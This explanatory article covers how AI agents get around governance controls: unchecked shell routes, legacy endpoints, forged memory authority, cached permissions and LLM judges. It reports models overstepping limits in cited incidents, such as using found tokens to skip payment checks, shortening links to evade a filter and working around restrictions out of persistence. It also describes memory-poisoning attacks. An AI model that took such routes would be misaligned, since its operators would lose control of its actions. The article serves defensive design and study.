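# How AI agents get around governance controls: direct calls, reused credentials and leftover debug facilities

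## How rules are enforced on an AI agent, and what counts as a bypass

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool might query a database, edit a file, send an email or run a command in a shell, a text interface that can start almost any other program on the machine. Organisations set rules for their agents. For example, one agent might be allowed to read customer records but not delete them, while another might need a person's approval before it spends money. The governance layer is the set of components that decide, enforce and record what an agent may do. The components below it (the agent, its tools and the services those tools call) should do only what it allows.

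A bypass occurs when an action takes effect without the check that policy requires for it. It need not involve a break-in. Ordinary engineering choices can leave a second, unchecked way to get the same result, and an agent can take it during routine work. An agent did this when it deleted a database at the company PocketOS, a case covered in a later section.

### One tool call, from request to database

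Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete old test accounts from a customer database. Company policy lets the agent delete test accounts and nothing else.

1. The agent program, which some writers call the harness or the host, assembles a text from the employee's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. It sends this text to the model.
2. The model returns text of its own. Part of it is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments: here, a deletion tool and a list of account numbers.
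3. An enforcement point compares the call with the policy and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. The enforcement point may sit inside the agent program or in a gateway, a separate service that receives tool calls, checks and logs them, and passes them on.
4. The tool sends the operation to the resource, in this case the database, along with a credential: a password, key or token that the database accepts as proof of authority.
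5. The database deletes the accounts. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model chooses its next step.

Tool calls have nearly the same format across vendors. *Tool-Use Binding* (2026), an Internet-Draft and so a work in progress, compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open standard by which agents discover and call tools). The labels differ, but each call consists of a name and some arguments, and the host program runs it. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains to staff and students that the model only produces a request and never touches the machine itself. Ordinary software carries out every action, so it can refuse a request.

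Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an enforcement point of this kind inside the agent program. Users and administrators write rules that deny a tool, allow it, or make the program ask first. According to Anthropic, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A rule that denies every `aws` command therefore also blocks a harmless one that a narrower rule allows.

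The request that runs must be the one the enforcement point approved. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, the component in front of the tool therefore freezes the complete request, including the recipient and any argument that affects scope, obtains a decision on that frozen version, and executes the same version.

How a control handles refusals also matters. *Kairos* (2026), a design that holds back an agent's effects until a monitor has validated them, requires the monitor to report each refusal to the agent, which might otherwise carry on as if the effect had taken place. But reporting refusals can leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an adversary who probes a protected action through the agent, learns something from the denial, and leaks it through a later call that looks harmless.

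### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an enforcement point

Developers often write a rule such as "never delete customer records" into the system prompt. This changes what the model tries to do, but it can't block a tool call. If the model produces a call that deletes records anyway, the agent program runs it.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) explains why the model is a poor judge of who is entitled to give it orders. The system prompt, stored memory and the results of earlier tool calls enter the model as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text). An attacker who can write to the memory can insert a claim of authority that the model cannot verify from the text alone.

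Leong tested this with a tool that deletes all files. The agent's memory held one record asking it to preserve the files and one forged record, with an authority header, ordering a clean-up. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the forged authority, the baseline rates were 0%, 36% and 62% respectively, so much of the deletion by GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did not depend on the forgery. A casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority got the files deleted on all ten model endpoints that Leong tried.

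The system prompt in those runs did not forbid deletion. In a separate set of 7,500 trials on 15 models, it did, and the models called the deletion tool in 1.76% of trials. Leong also changed the attack wordings, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the prohibition. Prompts plainly matter, but the models still made roughly 130 deletion calls despite an explicit ban. These are not the strongest models now available, and newer ones may do better, but a low rate on one set of prompts does not guarantee a low rate on others. Silverlock argues that a restriction does not count as a boundary if someone can talk their way past it.

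A prompt can also fail when the model believes it completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on security evaluations in which the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. More obedience would not have helped, because the prompt described a network limit that nobody had put in place.

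### The reference monitor

The idea of separating a check from the thing it controls is much older than language models. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might write a program to take it over. The study's central concept was the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells.

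Anderson set three requirements for a mechanism that implements this:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Anderson's explanation of "always invoked" is the part most relevant to agents. He wrote that any programs exempt from the check are part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The study's example was a Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write files, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check switched off. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify,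 and a number of penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

Later writers used the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts of a system on which security depends. A fault in any of these parts can break the policy, but misbehaviour elsewhere cannot. Designers of agent controls want to keep the model outside the trusted computing base. But if the agent has a shell with an unchecked route to the database, then by Anderson's rule the agent, including its model, becomes part of that base, even though nobody can analyse a large language model to the standard Anderson had in mind.

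Anderson thought a secure system was feasible on 1972 machines in one restricted case, a query system whose design included the check and whose users had only the query facilities, with no means of general programming. An agent resembles such a user if it has only a few narrow tools, but not if it has a shell, which allows general programming.

Tamper-proofing an agent's rules depends on who can edit them. In Claude Code, users cannot re-allow what a deny rule in the organisation's managed settings forbids, according to the University of Vermont. They can, however, widen access in its sandbox, which restricts what shell commands can reach, because settings from different sources merge and a permission to read overrides a prohibition. Anthropic warns that on machines without managed settings or an organisation's login, an add-on that the user installs can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

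*Agenra* (2026) shows how far verification can go. Its monitor checks calls with a core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code. The core's functions come with such proofs, but the proofs do not cover everything around the core. The deployment has to ensure that nobody can modify the monitor or the path by which calls reach the tools.

*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence for agents. One of its examples, CaMeL, extracts a plan from the user's trusted request and runs it in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each value came from. CaMeL still solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack.

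### Complete mediation, least privilege and fail-safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) drew eight design principles from the experience of the period. Three of them recur throughout the study of agents.

Complete mediation is the broadest principle: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also calls for scepticism about systems that save time by remembering an earlier authorisation, which a later section discusses.

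Least privilege means that each program and each user has only the privileges needed for the job. The agent in the example would have a credential that can delete test accounts and do nothing else. This limits what a mistake can affect, although it does not prevent mistakes, and it leaves fewer programs to audit afterwards.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses any access that no rule permits. They argued that this makes omissions easier to notice. A legitimate user will complain if an action is refused because someone left it off the list of permitted actions, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed because everything keeps working. Claude Code contains both designs. When it cannot fully parse a shell command, it asks the user for approval rather than treating the command as read-only. Its deny rules for shell commands, however,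 match the text of the command, so they do not match the same program started in a different form. Anthropic states that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

### Bypass paths as a graph

Complete mediation is easier to test with a diagram. Each component is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first can affect the second. In the example, the agent can reach the database through the gateway. It also has a shell on a machine that can connect to the database.

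```
agent ───► gateway ───► database
  │                        ▲
  └──────► shell ──────────┘
```

The components that apply the check required by policy mediate completely between an agent and a resource if every path from the agent to the resource passes through at least one of them. Any path that remains after deleting these components from the graph is a bypass path. Here the gateway is the only such component. Deleting it leaves the path from the agent through the shell to the database, so the gateway does not mediate completely, however good its rules are and however correctly it applies them.

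The graph shows which paths an agent can take, however rarely it takes them. An agent may send ten thousand calls through the gateway without ever opening the shell, but the path through the shell still exists. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that unwanted access paths go unnoticed because normal use does not exercise them. The arrows also depend on the operation. If the shell's account can only read the database, the gateway may mediate every deletion while half the reads bypass it. It is safest to draw one graph per operation and to include the routes that engineers use for repairs.

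Claude Code, for example, can reach a computer's files in two ways, according to the University of Vermont. It can use its built-in file tools, which run inside the Claude Code process, or it can use the shell and any programs the shell starts. Permission rules for particular files govern the built-in tools. The operating system's sandbox governs the shell but not the built-in reading tool. The university warns that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

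According to Anthropic, a rule that denies access to a file also covers the shell's familiar file commands, but not a script that opens the file directly. Similarly, limits on the web-fetching tool don't stop shell commands from making network requests. Anthropic's solution in both cases is to turn on the sandbox, because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every process the shell starts, whatever the text of the command. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe such a boundary as one that holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

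### Three conditions for a usable route

An arrow around the gateway is only dangerous if it works. That takes three things at once:

1. The resource can be reached from somewhere the agent can act. The shell's machine has a network connection to the database, say.
2. The resource accepts a credential that the agent can use, whether the agent received it for the task, inherited it from the user's account or found it in a file. A resource that asks for no credential meets this condition trivially.
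3. The resource applies no equivalent check of its own. The database will delete any account for anyone who logs in, because the rule about test accounts exists only in the gateway.

A route stops being a bypass path if it loses its connection or its credential, or if the missing check is added. An egress control removes the connection by limiting the network destinations that the agent's machine can reach. Silverlock requires one because perfect control of tool calls is useless if the agent can still open its own connection to the internet. A credential broker removes the credential by keeping the secrets and using them for the agent once it has authorised a request. Rules inside the database add the missing check, which in the graph is a new member of C directly in front of R. Least privilege often also adds a check in the database. If the only credential the agent can reach has a scope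 that excludes real customers, the database refuses the deletion.

All three conditions seem to have held in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. As Search Engine Journal reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens while working on an evaluation task. The tokens were in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser. The model used them to query the map's server directly and obtained public data that is normally available only for a fee. The server was reachable and accepted the tokens, and it evidently did not check for payment.

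### Failures that are not bypasses

The term "bypass" is worth reserving for cases in which an agent gets around a control, because these need different fixes from other unwanted actions. People often use it more loosely, for almost anything an agent does that its owners did not want.

Suppose the gateway in the example looks up each account in a directory to see whether it is a test account, and somebody has mislabelled a real customer's account. The check is deceived if the gateway runs it, gets a false answer and lets the deletion through. *Agenra* has the same case with addresses, where a compromised directory returns the wrong one while the monitor correctly follows its rule. Anthropic's October disclosure includes a less obvious instance. Some of Anthropic's tools for fetching web pages refuse addresses above a certain length to guard against injection attacks and similar threats, and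 several Claude models got past that limit with free link-shortening services. Presumably the tools applied the limit every time, but the shortened addresses no longer showed what it was meant to catch.

Or suppose nobody wrote the rule about real customers into the policy. The gateway then enforces the policy perfectly, but customers still disappear. *Agenra* points out that no monitor can enforce a missing rule. Closing off the shell would not prevent this either.

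A sound policy can also permit harmful actions. For example, an agent that is allowed to delete test accounts might delete them all the evening before a demonstration that needs them. Leong tested a similar case with an external monitor in a sandbox. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and no file outside the permitted scope was lost in 1,350 trials, although 83 deletion attempts targeted something outside it. Because these checks are deterministic, the result shows that they work as built, not how well they would withstand a determined attacker. But when the instruction came from a component with a valid token, files inside the scope were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. These deletions did not bypass the monitor, which checked the token and the scope but not whether anyone wanted the files deleted.

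*Kairos* describes a limit on any monitor that can only allow or block actions. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance, so the monitor has to err towards blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks. *Kairos* proposes staging changes and validating them before they become final, which works for files but much less well for messages to outsiders, which can't be recalled. *ConfGuard*, built for agents that plan industrial maintenance, tests whether a value in a tool call is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. Both approaches improve the check, but neither addresses calls that never reach it.

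It can be hard to tell a bypass from a bad policy. When a script opens a file that a Claude Code rule denies, this is a bypass, because nothing checked the opening of the file. One could say that the rule was merely too narrow, since Claude Code did check the command that started the script. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording settles the matter reasonably well, because it requires a check on the access itself and not on the request that led to it.

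A bypass doesn't require an attacker or a model with bad intentions. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for another way to finish the task, and a route its owners overlooked looks no different to it from one they intended. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October disclosure as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search through transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, the company found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, without compromising any outside system.

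## Direct calls that never reach the enforcement point

A gateway can check only the calls that reach it. Suppose the company in the running example has put one in front of its customer database and written sensible rules for the gateway's deletion tool. An agent might still delete an account through a shell command, code inside another tool, or a request to an older version of the same service, none of which those rules cover.

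### How a second route arises

The built-in shell is the plainest way for an agent to bypass a gateway. Coding agents come with tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages, and connecting a gateway adds to these tools without removing any. Teams have reason to leave the shell on because a gateway needs a connector, a piece of code that translates calls, for every service behind it, and some in-house build systems won't have one. The agent can use the shell to reach such a system, but a shell that can reach the build system can often reach the database too.

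A direct call can also sit inside an approved tool. Suppose the gateway approves a call to a tool that compiles a monthly report. If the tool uses a client library (ready-made code for talking to a particular service) that opens its own connection to the database, the queries don't pass through the gateway. Engineers may do this for speed. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a paper about a gateway of the same name, cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a permission check against a registry in the cloud. One check adds little to a model call, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests, but checking a thousand lookups one after another would add 53 seconds to a report. Speed is a weaker reason to bypass a gateway that holds its own copy of the rules, since Kodathala's took at most 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision.

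A company may release a new version of its service, with better permission checks or a delay before deletions become final, and put the gateway in front of only that version. The old endpoint, the address at which the earlier version accepts requests, keeps working because some scripts still call it and nobody has a full list of them. An agent that reads one of those scripts or old documentation can find the address quickly. An old endpoint at the hosting company Railway played a part in the PocketOS deletion.

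Many agent programs also let one agent start another, a subagent, to work on part of a job. If the check on the parent is a function that a developer attached to that agent alone, the subagent may start without it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap in OpenFang, a program for running agents. OpenFang checks the permissions of every agent it hosts and does not let a child exceed its parent's. But it can also pass work over the network to an agent hosted elsewhere, and it has no control over that agent's tools, memory or model calls. The reason is again compatibility, since the connection lets agents built on different software work together.

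All of these routes still need a connection, a usable credential and a resource that does not check for itself.

### aiAuthZ: a gateway and 15 models

Kodathala observed the problem with built-in tools in tests of two agent runtimes, the programs that run a model and carry out its tool calls. The tests left the runtimes' own shell, file and web tools on alongside an external gateway, and the model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools without ever consulting the gateway. Kodathala reports this in a single sentence, without naming the runtimes or giving the number of trials. The result therefore shows that connecting a gateway does not ensure that a model will use it, but not how often models bypass it.

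The aiAuthZ gateway runs on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Kodathala's threat model treats everything on the agent's side as untrusted: the process, the prompt, every document the model reads and every tool call it produces. An attacker can place text anywhere in the model's context, replay old messages, and try to take over another user's session or forge a signature. The attacker does not have the users' secret keys and has not broken into the gateway. The threat model does not cover an owner who orders a destructive action that the owner has the right to order. It also does not cover a runtime that keeps its own overlapping tools, and Kodathala makes whoever deploys the system responsible for closing that route.

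The gateway decides who is asking without relying on what the model has read:

1. The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a random number that works only once.
2. The gateway verifies the signature, rejects a message whose time is off by more than 300 seconds (the default), and ties the session to that user.
3. The agent attaches the identifier of the latest verified message to each tool call. The gateway looks up that user's role and checks whether the role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the calls are coming too fast.

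The gateway takes the caller's identity from the signature, so text in a document cannot give a request the owner's authority. In the default set-up, however, the gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's runtime carries out the action. The runtime presumably needs its own connection and credential to do that, and these could also be used to bypass the gateway. An optional mode avoids this weakness by having the gateway forward approved calls itself.

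Kodathala tested how far models protect themselves, using eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. In each scenario, the model had dangerous tools and received a request from an unauthorized person. Kodathala ran every model through each scenario five times, at different randomness settings, and counted the scenario as failed if the model made the dangerous call even once.

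| Scenarios refused | Models |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 (100%) | Fable 5 |
| 6 of 8 (75%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiniMax M3, Sonnet 5 |
| 5 of 8 (62%) | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 4 of 8 (50%) | GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 3 of 8 (38%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 1 of 4 (25%) | Qwen3 Max, on half the scenarios because of limits on its use |

Opus 4.8 cost the most per case, roughly 20 times as much as the cheapest model, and refused half the attacks. With eight scenarios, one more refusal raises a model's refusal rate by 12.5 percentage points, so neighbouring rows hardly differ, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is harder to dismiss. A content classifier that Kodathala ran on the same prompts flagged only four of the eight, because the attacks read like ordinary requests.

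With the gateway in the path, no dangerous call from any of the 15 models reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that this is close to true by definition, because the test treated the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved those tools for owners. The result does show that the outcome was the same for weak and strong models. The test sent every call to the policy engine, so the result doesn't cover calls that bypass it.

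Comparing designs shows more about what the signatures contribute. The full design blocked all nine attacks taken from *Agents of Chaos*. A version that checked arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. In the five it missed, an impostor used a tool that the real owner needs, such as a shell, so a rule about the tool alone must either allow both people to use it or block both. A version with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none. Kodathala reimplemented the logic of these two rival designs rather than running the original systems, one of which is meant to work alongside a separate policy engine.

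The gateway also prevented some legitimate work. Kodathala tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, using Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash with 20 task-attack pairs per condition. No attack succeeded against either model, even without a defence. The gateway still blocked seven calls that served the attacker's goals, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, because it allowed payments only to payees already on a list. Without an attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Signatures did not affect this result, because the injected instruction acted under the real user's name. Any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls, both harmful and legitimate.

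Kodathala also tested a running gateway. In four cases, a model tried to call a dangerous tool over MCP, and the gateway denied all four calls. In a separate set-up with OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime, the gateway denied a shell call from a user who was not the owner. Kodathala did not run the full destructive sequence on an unprotected machine.

*aiAuthZ* is a single-author preprint, and Kodathala wrote the policies and test scenarios as well as the system they test. The code and transcripts are public, so others can repeat the analysis. The larger gap is that Kodathala did not compare the gateway with a defence inside the agent's process, such as CaMeL, under matched conditions. The experiments therefore can't show whether moving the check to another machine improves security beyond what the same rules would achieve within the agent, which is the point designers disagree about.

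### Inside the agent's process or outside it

The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) presented in April, runs its checks inside the agent's process. Frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and CrewAI, already let developers register functions that run around a tool call. The toolkit plugs into these hooks, so a team can add rules without rewriting its agent. Each check is an ordinary function call, and Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the total overhead as under 0.1 milliseconds for one agent in one process. When agents exchange messages across machines, the overhead is 5 to 50 milliseconds per exchange, mostly from cryptography and the network.

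Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware rather than isolation, and relies on the underlying containers, network rules and account permissions to stop escape attempts. In other documentation, it states that the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, as it is for every Python agent framework, and recommends running each agent in a separate container where security needs are high. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the toolkit can also run outside the agent's process on Microsoft's Azure cloud, as a sidecar (a companion container beside the agent's own).

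Zou and colleagues object to running the policy engine in the same process as the agent's tools. The engine, its rules and the tools share memory, so code running there can change the rules, skip the hook or call a tool's function directly. I think how much this matters depends on whether the agent can run code in that process.

A model that only emits tool calls cannot access the interpreter's memory, but an agent with a tool that runs Python inside the process may be able to. The documentation for smolagents, another framework, warns that its built-in Python executor is not a security sandbox. If the agent has a shell, the hook does not check the actions inside scripts, which is the same gap that Claude Code's rules have.

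In its list of limitations, Microsoft notes that if a developer adds the toolkit but forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as governed. If an error occurs during a check, however, the toolkit refuses the action. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered a strict mode that denies any action that no rule allows, and a command that reports permissive defaults.

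Microsoft plans to make its Agent Control Specification the toolkit's policy language. A single rules file then gives the same verdict in programs written in different languages, at eight points between an agent's start-up and its shutdown. Security teams don't have to rewrite their policy for every framework. But the program that hosts the agent still supplies the facts for each decision and carries out the verdict, so the rules have no effect if the host never requests a verdict or doesn't enforce it.

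AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues, puts the checks in a separate kernel. The agent reaches models, tools and storage through three adapters that the kernel controls. Before a tool runs, the kernel determines which files and network addresses that run may use. It then installs the list through eBPF, a facility for running small checks inside Linux, and any program the tool starts inherits its limits.

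The kernel also creates subagents, which closes the route through an unchecked child. It issues permissions to the child only if they form a subset of the parent's, limits how deep the chain can go, and cancels every descendant when someone revokes the parent. Where several parties set permissions, the agent gets only what all of them allow:

S_effective = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context

If the developer and the operator both allow an agent to read and delete accounts, but the current context allows only reading, the agent can only read.

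The design's drawback is its large trusted part, which includes a registry of agent identities, the kernel, the adapters, the operating system's eBPF machinery and even two classifiers that are themselves language models. This is far from Anderson's requirement that the trusted part be small enough to verify. Linux supports eBPF well, but other systems support it much less. Somebody also has to write an accurate list of what each tool needs. Zou and colleagues argue for the design's security properties from its structure, but have not yet measured its speed or its resistance to attack.

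That argument depends on a familiar assumption, that the agent has no credentials of its own and no direct access to files. If it has either, the kernel does not mediate completely, and Zou and colleagues leave it to the deployer to prevent this. They even allow the kernel to run as a library embedded in the agent's software, because the guarantee still holds if the agent has no other credentials or connections. They thereby concede a good part of Microsoft's case. What the agent can reach matters at least as much as where the check runs, and an in-process check on an agent with three narrow tools may well be harder to bypass than a remote gateway for an agent that also has an open shell.

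Any outside control also depends on what the runtime exposes to it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes a single decision-maker whose verdicts the network, identity, endpoint and data systems carry out. Tallam wants it present at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to sealing the record of what happened. All present runtimes expose the moment a tool call takes effect, but few expose the forming of a plan, and the steps in between are exposed inconsistently. In practice, an outside control can count on seeing only the call, when it has little information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

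A rule that requires a person's consent before the agent sends an external email doesn't cover a calendar invitation that carries the same text to the same outsider. Tallam therefore ties approval to the capability, in this case sending anything outside the company, rather than to a particular tool. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, Tallam's test program never gave an agent more authority than the chain allowed, and its decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. But the program simulates both the agent and the systems that enforce the decisions, so the results can't show whether a real runtime would submit every action for a decision.

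### Closing the second route

The simplest remedy is to turn off the built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's, so that the model can't call them. This is also the weakest remedy, because an update or a hurried engineer can turn them back on, and a library inside another tool can still make direct calls. The agent also loses some functions until somebody writes the missing connectors.

An automatic check can detect when the setting changes. Kodathala supplies a program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes and exits with an error if it finds the gateway registered beside overlapping shell, file or web tools. It passed a locked-down configuration and failed one that left the tools on. Kodathala advises running it in the automated tests whenever the software changes, rather than just once at installation. Such a program finds only the runtimes and tools its author has listed,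 and a clean configuration file does not show what the machine can reach.

Egress control can block routes that nobody listed. Kodathala describes a deployment in which the agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and cannot access the host's files. The shell still works, but it can only connect to outside systems through the gateway, as can any library, script or subagent on that machine. This removes the arrow from the shell to the database in the earlier diagram. Kodathala reports no experiment on this deployment, so the argument for it relies on how networks work, which is fairly solid evidence if the configuration matches the description.

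Egress control brings back the problem of the missing connector in a more severe form. An agent on a closed network can't download a software package or read a manual online until someone provides a route, and each exception may become a bypass path. An exception for a whole host is particularly risky when the old and new endpoints share that host, because the rule permits both. Many organisations may not have the control switched on. Sophos, a security company, notes that most agent programs come with some kind of sandbox, but it is often optional, as in Claude Code and OpenClaw. Kodathala ranks a credential broker above egress control, because a tool that gets round the gateway then has no secret to use.

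The most robust remedy is for the resource to enforce the rule itself. In the example, the database would let the agent's account delete only rows marked as test accounts. The rule would apply to a command from the shell and to a query from a library or a subagent. *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* (Krishnaprasad) describes this approach at the software company Salesforce, which sends all data access through one layer between the callers and the underlying systems. The layer applies the same policies to a person at a screen, a program using an API and an autonomous agent, down to single rows and fields. This is a vendor's account of its own product and includes no measurements, but the approach follows the principle of complete mediation by checking the access itself.

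The rule has to be in a layer that both endpoints use, such as the database. If a company writes it into the new endpoint's code, requests to the old endpoint bypass it. Enforcing rules at the resource also means maintaining them in many places, and a company can't add them to a service that someone else runs. Tallam observes that connectors typically grant broad access, such as access to a whole mailbox when the task concerns one thread. For services like that, the gateway may be the only place to add a narrower rule.

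### What the resource can check and the gateway cannot

A gateway can check a request, its arguments and any data it looks up, but that data can change before the database acts on the request. Suppose the gateway finds that an account is a test account and forwards a request to delete it, but a salesperson converts it to a real customer's account before the deletion runs. The database can prevent this by checking that the account is still a test account and deleting it in a single transaction. The gateway can prevent it only if the database lets it attach that condition to the request.

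The gateway may also be unable to detect everything a request does inside the database. When a request deletes one account, rules stored in the database can delete its invoices and messages too, but the gateway receives only the account number. Similarly, a gateway that allows 20 deletions a day counts only the calls that pass through it, while the database can also count deletions made by scripts and staff.

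*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a way to pass some of this information to the checkpoint. A "site action contract" records what an action changes on the target system, how risky it is and whether anyone can reverse it. The checkpoint combines the contract with the agent's permissions and the owner's instructions, and applies the strictest verdict. This would help with the invoices, whose deletion follows from a fixed rule, but not with the account whose owner changed a moment ago, because a contract describes a type of action and not the current state of one record.

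Checks at the resource can also miss leaks. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a credential for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Using the credential to post a meeting summary is fine, but if the agent has already read a confidential document, the same post may leak the document's contents. Slack receives only a valid credential and a message. Connecting the message with the document requires a check that follows the agent's session, which is a good reason to keep one near the agent even when every resource has sound rules.

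Routing every call through the enforcement point would not improve the agent's judgement. Tallam states that the architecture only stops an agent from exceeding its authority and does not improve one that keeps proposing poor but authorised actions. Kaul and colleagues propose that owners write down more of what they expect, such as when a refund within the agent's limit still needs a manager's approval.

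## Checks weakened or skipped for speed

Even when every call goes through the enforcement point, the check there may be incomplete. The gateway in front of the customer database might reuse a decision from five minutes ago, analyse only part of a long request, or let a call through because the check took too long. These gaps are harder to spot than an open shell because the call still appears in the gateway's log.

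### Where the pressure comes from

Checking fixed rules takes very little time. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls during a task. If each rule lookup takes 0.03 milliseconds, the longest Kodathala measured for an aiAuthZ decision, the lookups add 6 milliseconds in total. But rules can't settle questions that take some judgement, such as whether a deletion fits what the user asked for, so some designs have a second language model judge them. If that model checks every call and takes an assumed 800 milliseconds each time, it adds 160 seconds to the same task, so the judge is the first thing anyone trying to speed up the agent will look at.

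Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, measured how long such judges take and how well they work. The paper proposes a Layered Governance Architecture with four controls: a sandbox, a judge that compares each call with the task, short-lived signed tokens for messages between agents, and an append-only log. To test the judge, Ge assembled 1,081 samples, each pairing a task with a tool call; 504 were legitimate and 577 malicious. The malicious calls came from injected instructions, poisoned documents, and plugins that did more than they declared.

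The table leaves out the plugin samples. Its ranges cover the Chinese and English versions of the test. In the last two rows, the second model checks only the calls that the first would block, and a call is blocked only if both models would block it.

| Judge | Median delay (ms) | Malicious calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 482–497 | 94.3–95.8% | 27.5–29.2% |
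| Llama-3.1-8B | 639–723 | 97.8–98.0% | 37.5–37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 883–1,163 | 98.2–98.5% | 9.7–20.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,023–1,127 | 93.0–95.4% | 3.2–12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,981–2,166 | 95.0–96.5% | 23.7–34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 2,658–2,979 | 94.7–95.6% | 6.0–9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 2,779–3,001 | 91.9–92.6% | 1.9–6.7% |

BART-MNLI, a much smaller text classifier, took only 204–258 milliseconds but blocked fewer than 10% of the malicious calls. The plugins were harder for every model. The judges that could also recognise harmless plugins blocked 75–94% of the malicious ones.

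These rates probably overstate how well the judges perform. GPT-4o-mini wrote the samples, and Ge checked the labels on a tenth of them by hand. When Ge wrote 30 new samples specifically to evade a judge, the three models tested blocked only 50–63%. The delay measurements are easier to trust, although they depend on the hardware and on how much text the judge writes. In a run of 100 samples through all four layers, the median call took 980 milliseconds, of which about 18 were spent outside the judge.

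### Decisions stored for reuse

A gateway can save time by caching a decision. For example, it can check once whether the agent may delete test accounts and apply the result to later calls. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this practice because someone's authority may change after the check.

Suppose the gateway stores a permission for 300 seconds and an administrator revokes it after 10. The stored copy stays usable for another 290 seconds. An agent making two calls a second can make 580 calls in that time, and the gateway will record every one as allowed.

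The number of calls allowed after a permission is revoked is the call rate multiplied by the time left in the cache. The worst case is 600 calls, if the administrator revokes the permission just after the gateway stores it. With a cache lifetime of 5 seconds, the worst case is 10. The shorter lifetime still avoids nine out of ten lookups at this call rate, so caching beyond the first few seconds adds most of the exposure but only a small part of the speed gain.

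Permissions can also go stale without anyone choosing a cache lifetime. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code records that version 2.1.98, released in April 2026, fixed a bug in which the program kept applying an allow rule after an administrator had removed it from the organisation's settings. The rule stayed active until the user restarted the program. An agent session can run for hours, so this may be far longer than any cache lifetime an engineer would choose.

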